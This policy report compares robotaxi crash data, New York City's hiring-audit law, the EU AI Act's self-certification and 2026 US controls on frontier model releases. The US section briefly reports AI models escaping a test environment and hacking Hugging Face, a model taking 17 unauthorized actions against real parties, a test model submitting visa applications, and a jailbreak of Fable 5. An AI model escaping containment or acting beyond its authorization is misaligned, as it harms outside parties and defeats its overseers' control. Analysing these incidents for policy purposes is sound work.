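Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, over a thousand times the new minimum for each stage of testing, but its cars still had trouble with closed lanes. Longer tests before launch would probably not have found every such fault, because road closures vary too much. California benefited more here from its power to ban one kind of driving while the company worked on a fix.

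### What crash reports can show

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which gives outsiders a record that doesn't depend on state permits. The California State Assembly paper counts 927 crashes in the year before its June 2026 hearing. For the period since 2021, it counts 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious, and two deaths.

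The paper lists 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These counts don't show that Texas's lighter rules are safer, because most testing and service has taken place in California. Most crashes would happen there even if every car were equally safe. A fair comparison needs the number of miles driven in each state over the same period, which the federal crash reports don't provide.

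The reports also include crashes that other drivers caused. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022. Many of these may have been the other driver's fault, but a robotaxi can contribute by braking hard unnecessarily. NHTSA investigated Cruise for such braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

Even with good mileage figures, deaths would be too rare to show much about robotaxi safety. By September 2026 Waymo had driven about 200 million more miles than Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis, which had reached one million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. At the national average of one death per 75 million miles, 200 million miles would produce about 2.7 deaths. The whole industry had reported two by June. If robotaxis were exactly as dangerous as average traffic,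 there would be two or fewer deaths about half the time. The comparison is also crude because robotaxis drive on different roads from the average car. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are common enough for a better test, if researchers compare them with human crashes on the same streets.

The evidence on Tesla is even thinner. *Waymo Tops Texas Robotaxi Registrations as Tesla's Fleet Trails*, from the news-summary site Particle.news, cites 17 incidents in Tesla's Austin fleet from July 2025 to April 2026. The cars carried safety monitors for more than half of that period, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Tesla has since reported that its cars drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a monitor between January 22 and October 18, 2026. The Austin incidents and Dallas miles can't be used to calculate an incident rate because they cover different cities and periods.

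### The permit or the company?

The available data are not yet enough to distinguish the effect of a state's permit system from that of the company. Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but has not been through California's process for driverless service. If Tesla's cars in Texas crashed more often than Waymo's in California, the cause could be the lighter Texas rules, Tesla's technology, or the roads.

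Comparing Tesla and Waymo within Texas could show which company is safer there, but not whether California's rules make companies safer, because both companies would be operating under Texas rules. Comparing Waymo's cars in Texas with its cars in California would not isolate the effect of the rules either. A company that improves its software to satisfy California can use the same software in Austin, and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways shows that it may also apply California's restrictions in Texas. Texas could then appear safe partly because of work that California required.

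Fleet size alone can give a misleading comparison of Tesla and Waymo. In mid-November Tesla had more registered cars in Texas, and for one week in October its cars drove more miles in Austin. But Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

Nevada may soon provide a useful comparison. In August 2026 its transportation authority approved Tesla and Waymo for paid driverless service in the county that includes Las Vegas (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first year and Waymo up to 1,000. If both report their crashes and miles in Nevada and Texas, researchers could check whether the gap between their crash rates is smaller in Nevada, where officials approve each operator. Two companies would still be a tiny sample, and each state's roads might suit one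 company better.

Texas could make its record much more useful without delaying launches. It could require companies to report all crashes, long stoppages, and monthly mileage in each city, with separate totals for miles driven with and without a person supervising. California's new rules already require companies to report miles and stoppages. Texas could also let its department restrict a fleet immediately when there is good evidence of danger, then hold a prompt hearing.

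Congress or NHTSA could require every operator, including those in Texas, to file a safety case before carrying passengers. This would add work before launch, but it need not make operators wait for approval. Each company would write its own case, so the requirement would help only if someone outside the company checked the case against how the cars actually drive.

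## Hiring software in New York City and high-risk AI in the European Union

Texas at least makes a robotaxi company file signed statements with the state. New York City lets an employer use AI to screen job applicants without filing anything, provided an outside auditor has tested the software for bias. The European Union has chosen self-certification for most AI systems it considers high-risk, but those rules don't apply yet.

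### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

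The city does not approve tools or collect the audits. The law is therefore a permit by rule that does not require notice to the agency, although job seekers are supposed to see the audit results.

Each employer also decides whether the law covers it. Under DCWP's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment. For example, the law covers an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a résumé score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a skills test. If the employer raises the interview's weight to 40% and cuts the test's to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other factor and the law stops applying, even though the software is the same.

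### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool passes 300 of the men (50%) and 152 of the women (38%). The impact ratio for women is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Passing eight more women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. When a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

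Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. The first US case of algorithmic hiring bias, which an employer settled with federal regulators in 2023, was about age.

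Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for an audit, which can also hide a problem at one of them. For example, ten employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At each of nine, the tool passes 50 men and 48 women, and at the tenth it passes 50 men and 30 women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.60 at the tenth employer, but that employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.92.

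An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for small groups are unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also lets an audit exclude certain periods if it discloses the exclusion, and lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have also found these tests hard to apply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the problems they met while building audit software for their company, Eticas.ai.

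### What 155 students found

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| | Employers checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
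|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, but the researchers added employers they already knew had posted audits, so the 5% may overstate how common audits were.

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided its tool falls outside the law. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students didn't find. It may also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a bad result. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that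 comply but not the ones that don't.

Employers' replies to the emails show that compliance depends heavily on how they read the law. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

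Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a public tracker had listed audits from 25 companies, two of which later took theirs down. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the news service that this probably meant low compliance. Her guess is reasonable because surveys suggest AI is widespread in recruitment, but the tracker data aren't enough to confirm it.

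A posted audit doesn't prove compliance either. The 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports, because some had copied their vendor's. Even a pooled audit must include the employer's own data, so two employers should not have identical reports.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios (2%) were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

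An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. Penalties for one violation every day for a year would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.76 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. In the earlier model of a firm deciding whether to comply, the risk of such a lawsuit adds to the cost of complying. What employers published fits this explanation, but the study can't prove that they withheld bad results.

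### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They work for a company that sells bias audits, so they benefit if employers fear enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper gives the same totals.

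We can't turn these findings into a compliance rate, because the 17 violations are only potential and several may belong to one company. DCWP also took its list from research on employers that had published audits, so both reviews covered only companies that had at least tried to comply. Still, DCWP's reviewers missed most of what another government office considered doubtful in the same public documents.

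DCWP was poorly equipped for this work. It testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. It had arranged for the city's technology office to help, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP didn't consistently use that help when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

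The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Most rejected applicants don't know that software scored them, so even a hotline that routed every call correctly would probably have brought in few complaints.

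DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators nobody has complained about. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Because DCWP depends on complaints and receives so few, it has little evidence that violations are rare.

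### What the city has done since

Later that December, the City Council passed a new law on hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only requires the technology department to study how such tools and other algorithms affect the city's own workers, and it does not change Local Law 144.

DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, outlined a strategy for AI in the fall of 2026 that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Those laws could include Local Law 144. In August, however, Washington Legal Foundation still described enforcement of the law as quiet and cited no new cases.

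Other states have not copied New York City's audit rule, which requires measuring bias but does not forbid a biased outcome. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, but it does not require anyone to measure bias. It also requires employers to notify employees, though it has postponed its detailed rules on those notices.

Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires only notices. It also lets courts consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination cases. This could encourage employers to test their tools, because a good result may help them in court, but they would still have little reason to publish a bad one.

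### How a provider approves its own system in the EU

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Two groups of systems count as high-risk: AI for listed uses (such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing) and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (such as medical devices). Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. This avoids a weakness of New York's law, which regulates employers even though most lease their tools from vendors and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the tools work.

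For nearly all the listed uses, the provider checks its own system. The Act calls this internal control. A company that sells résumé-ranking software would go through these steps:

1. It sets up a quality management system and designs the software to meet the Act's requirements on risk, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.
2. It writes a technical file explaining how the software works and how it meets those requirements.
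3. It checks its quality system and the file against the Act, and confirms that it really developed the software in the way the file describes.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which tells buyers that the product meets EU rules.
5. It registers itself and the software in an EU database.

The company can then start selling without waiting for an official to read the file, which makes this self-certification with notice. It must keep monitoring the software and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file, order corrections or take the software off the market. The company can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

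An EU inspector should have a much easier start than one in New York, because the EU inspector has a list of systems to sample from and a file to compare with each product. But the EU requirements are less precise than a formula like the impact ratio. For example, the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two competent engineers could disagree about what that is for a résumé ranker.

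Testing for bias also raises a privacy problem, because the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows providers to use such data for this purpose only if other data would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### Which systems need an outside body

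Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical traits, or infer their emotions. Their providers can still choose internal control if they fully follow harmonized standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognized. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a third-party verifier that a national authority has approved.

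AI in a regulated product goes through the same assessment procedure as the product. If a medical device needs a notified body, that body must also check the AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonized standards. A manufacturer can use that option for a product with high-risk AI only if it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

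Because the standards are late, biometric companies and some manufacturers that could have checked their own systems must use an outside body until the standards exist. A company that ranks job applicants never needs an outside body, even without a standard to check its software against.

### How a provider can exempt its own system

A provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even though it is meant for a listed use. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four limited kinds of work:

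| What the system does | Example |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improves work a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a letter |
| Detects patterns in earlier decisions, for a person to review | Flagging a teacher's unusual grades |
| Prepares for a later assessment | Translating documents in a case file |

A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. Software that ranks résumés would normally be high-risk for that reason, while software that only copies résumés into a standard layout might not be. Many products will be harder to classify. Summarizing a résumé could count as preparatory work, but if the summary leaves out half of someone's experience, the omission may determine whether that person gets an interview.

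A provider claiming an exemption must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system and give the reasoning to authorities if they ask. Under the 2026 amendments, the database entry still names the condition the provider relies on but no longer has to summarize why the provider thinks the system meets it. Journalists and competitors can see which companies have claimed an exemption but will find it harder to spot a weak claim.

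This is still a clear improvement on New York, where an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it leaves no record of that decision. If the city required employers to register such decisions, DCWP could check a sample, and the 23 employers that told the researchers the law didn't apply would at least have had to record their reasons.

### Dates and missing standards

The rules for hiring software and other listed uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On July 24, nine days earlier, the EU published the amendments postponing them.

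| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A system that is on the market before its new compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company launches a résumé ranker in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the ranker to new customers without ever doing the self-assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they haven't changed. As with FDA-cleared medical devices, the company will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it will have an incentive to decide that it isn't.

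EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce them were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards are supposed to turn the law's requirements into concrete processes that companies can follow. Authorities must also presume that a provider that follows a harmonized standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

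The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Some official guidance is due only shortly before then. For example, the European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after launch. A company that builds its software earlier will have to guess at some of what authorities expect.

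### No compliance record yet

Internal control under the AI Act has no compliance record, because the rule hasn't taken effect and no provider has had to use it. Nobody can yet say how many providers will complete the steps properly, how many will wrongly exempt themselves, or how often authorities will check. The EU is therefore not yet evidence that self-certification works for AI or that it fails.

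The database should eventually show how many systems providers have registered and how many they have exempted, but not how many unregistered systems are on the market or how many registered ones meet the requirements. To learn that, authorities would have to test a random sample of systems and publish the results.

### For and against internal control

The main argument for internal control is that there are too few qualified people to check every system. The AI Act's preamble says that existing certifiers have worked mainly on product safety, and that limiting outside assessment is suitable at least for an initial phase. The 2026 amendments also suggest a shortage of assessors. They temporarily let bodies already approved under certain product laws assess AI in those products, and give them until January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

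As a hypothetical example, if providers launched 5,000 high-risk systems a year and each outside check took 40 working days, Europe would need about 900 full-time assessors. With only 300, two thirds of the systems would go unchecked in the first year, and the queue would grow every year after that. EPA's backlog of new chemicals shows that such a queue is plausible.

Internal control also assigns the assessment to the provider, which knows its training data and past failures better than any outside assessor could. Writing the technical file may force the provider to look for faults it would otherwise have ignored.

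The provider has a conflict of interest because it makes money only if its system passes. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid often reported compliance falsely, and a company's own staff are even less independent. The threat of a fine should make some providers more careful, but it depends on authorities finding the violations. In New York, however, DCWP reviewed 32 sets of published documents and missed most of the problems the Comptroller found. A European technical file will be much longer and harder to judge than those documents.

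Harm from these systems is also hard to see. A driverless car that runs into a construction zone attracts attention, but if a résumé ranker puts a qualified woman in 200th place, she only gets a rejection email or hears nothing. An authority that waits for complaints may therefore never learn which systems are biased.

Authorities could also answer these objections by checking a random sample of systems after launch. If they picked 5% of the 5,000 systems and gave each the same 40-day check, they would need about 45 assessors instead of 900. Gujarat's researchers also used random checks to keep auditors honest. These checks would come too late for people whom a bad system had already rejected, but providers would know that someone might test their claims, and Europe would get its first real compliance rate.

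## How the United States controlled frontier model releases in 2026

The European Union has postponed its high-risk rules until the end of 2027 or later. In 2026, the United States had two systems for controlling the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under state law, a developer can release a model without prior approval if it publishes a safety framework and follows it. Federal officials had no statute written for AI releases, but in June they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

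### State laws that let developers write the conditions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A catastrophic risk means an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies also may not mislead the public about their compliance. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 likewise let a developer release a model if it publishes and follows a framework and reports incidents.

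These laws work like a permit by rule, except that the developer writes most of the conditions. A gas company in Texas has to stay under the state's 25-ton cap, whereas a company under SB 53 sets its own limits. The state therefore doesn't have to write technical tests that would soon be out of date. But every promise a company adds is another it can break, so the law gives developers a reason to write short, vague frameworks.

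In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level, such as measures to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Midas alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

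OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Whoever is right about the model, OpenAI wrote an unclear condition and then adopted the reading that allowed the launch. An agency can also write an unclear rule, but the company it regulates can't settle what the rule means.

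The second complaint, in September, is easier to check. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a new framework in May to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Midas found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

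OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal framework that doesn't cover loss of control. Astra got that framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". OpenAI says it is confident it complies with the law. It may have assigned tiers internally, but the public can't tell whether it did.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A firm that weighs only money, as in the earlier model, would comply only if complying cost less than the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The risk of lawsuits and bad publicity probably matters more to a company of OpenAI's size.

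California has been more active over a separate incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI said its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September.

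In November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

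The Hugging Face breach arose from tests of a model that OpenAI had not released, so neither a framework nor a federal sign-off before launch would necessarily have prevented it. Rules that apply only at release don't cover what a company does with its models beforehand.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order directed officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies, in consultation with other officials.

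The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer would help choose. If those partners then used the model for another 30 days before its public release, the public would wait 60 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

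The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days. Because the program is voluntary, a developer could presumably release its model anyway, which makes the deadline less important than it was for new chemicals under default approval. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't use it to challenge a slow review or a wrong classification.

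Under one clause, nothing in the section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. This stops officials from using the order to create a licensing system, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

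Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the legal basis for the controls is export law, which lets the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department doesn't publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

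Applying this power to an AI model was new. The department had said in published opinions that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted existing law covered it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still considered the legal authority plausible.

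The government eased the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

### The dispute over the danger

The directive came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

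Officials had a serious reason to act quickly. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. If the safeguards had a flaw, criminals could have used the model against hospitals or banks before the company fixed it, and a later ban could not have undone the damage. Such models could also cause trouble on their own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how Fable 5 behaves in ordinary use.

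Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's technique got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, and Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5.

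The value of withdrawing Fable 5 depends on whether attackers can get the same help from other models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 19 days without Fable 5 cost its users $500 million and that a major cyberattack would cause $50 billion in damage. Withdrawing the model is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. It could do that if only Fable 5 gives attackers the help they need, but it would have almost no effect if Haiku 4.5 gives them the same help.

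Anthropic had an interest in finding that the jailbreak was harmless, and the government never published its own evidence. Anthropic also reports that federal testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the controls look like an overreaction in hindsight. But officials had to decide within days, before Anthropic had finished its comparison.

In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, reports that some users complained that the model was more restricted after its return.

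### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

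OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own customers after refusing a similar one, so few companies in its position would have treated the request as optional. If a company believes it needs officials' approval to launch, then approval is required in practice, whatever the order calls it.

OpenAI cooperated but objected to making such government access the "long-term default" for new models. The risk analysis firm RANE, which quotes OpenAI's objection, warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. A twelve-day wait is unlikely to do much harm by itself. The concern is more serious if every major model has to wait, and if the length of the wait is unpredictable.

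### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. It briefed selected companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish the document, so most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources.

The framework reportedly covers closed models, which developers don't let others download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it reportedly doesn't define either term clearly. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from different agencies will review it. During that time the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model, which could reduce the risk of accidents inside the company. Most release rules ignore that risk.

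The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap because a government can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. Some makers of open models also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress also calls it licensing and fears that a president could use it to reward allies. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked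 the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the briefings.

The secrecy also makes it hard to say how the government handled releases after August. The order makes federal access subject to nondisclosure rules and doesn't require anyone to announce a review. In early September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it had given its own highest rating for cyber risk. Officials may have tested Astra for 30 days and had good reasons to allow its release after stopping Fable 5 over one jailbreak. But outsiders can't compare the two decisions without published criteria or results.

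### The joint commitment and its auditors

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a set of voluntary promises at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, keep the models from hacking other systems, submit to outside audits, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

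The president then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that by mid-October the task force had told developers to report such incidents.

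On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, now listed in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
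| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced many false reports. The announced terms include none of the measures that worked there, such as random assignment and rechecks, though the AI companies' auditors may be more honest.

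*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. It calls the agreement a positive step in many ways and a path toward self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open. State law could also give these promises some force, because California can fine a company for breaking an audit commitment that it included in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53.

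### How the two systems compare

| | SB 53 | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 request | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | 19 days | 12 days until clearance | Up to 30 days of testing |
| Notice | About three months between signing and taking effect | Effective immediately, after a failed request | Before the planned launch | Private briefing for selected companies |
| Published criteria or reasons | Public law, with conditions written by each developer | No | No | No |
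| Right of appeal | A defense in court if the state sues | Lawsuit | None needed in theory, since OpenAI could refuse | None created by the order |
| Who it applied to | All large developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Closed models, reportedly |

The federal delays were short compared with EPA's reviews of new chemicals. But officials had only a few models to handle, and the White House was paying close attention. The delays could get longer if the number of covered models grows faster than the number of qualified testers.

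The government did worse on the other measures. Its letter gave Anthropic only an outline of its reasons, with no details of the security concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but few lawsuits produce a ruling within 19 days. In a fast-moving market, a right of appeal is useful only if someone can hear the case within days.

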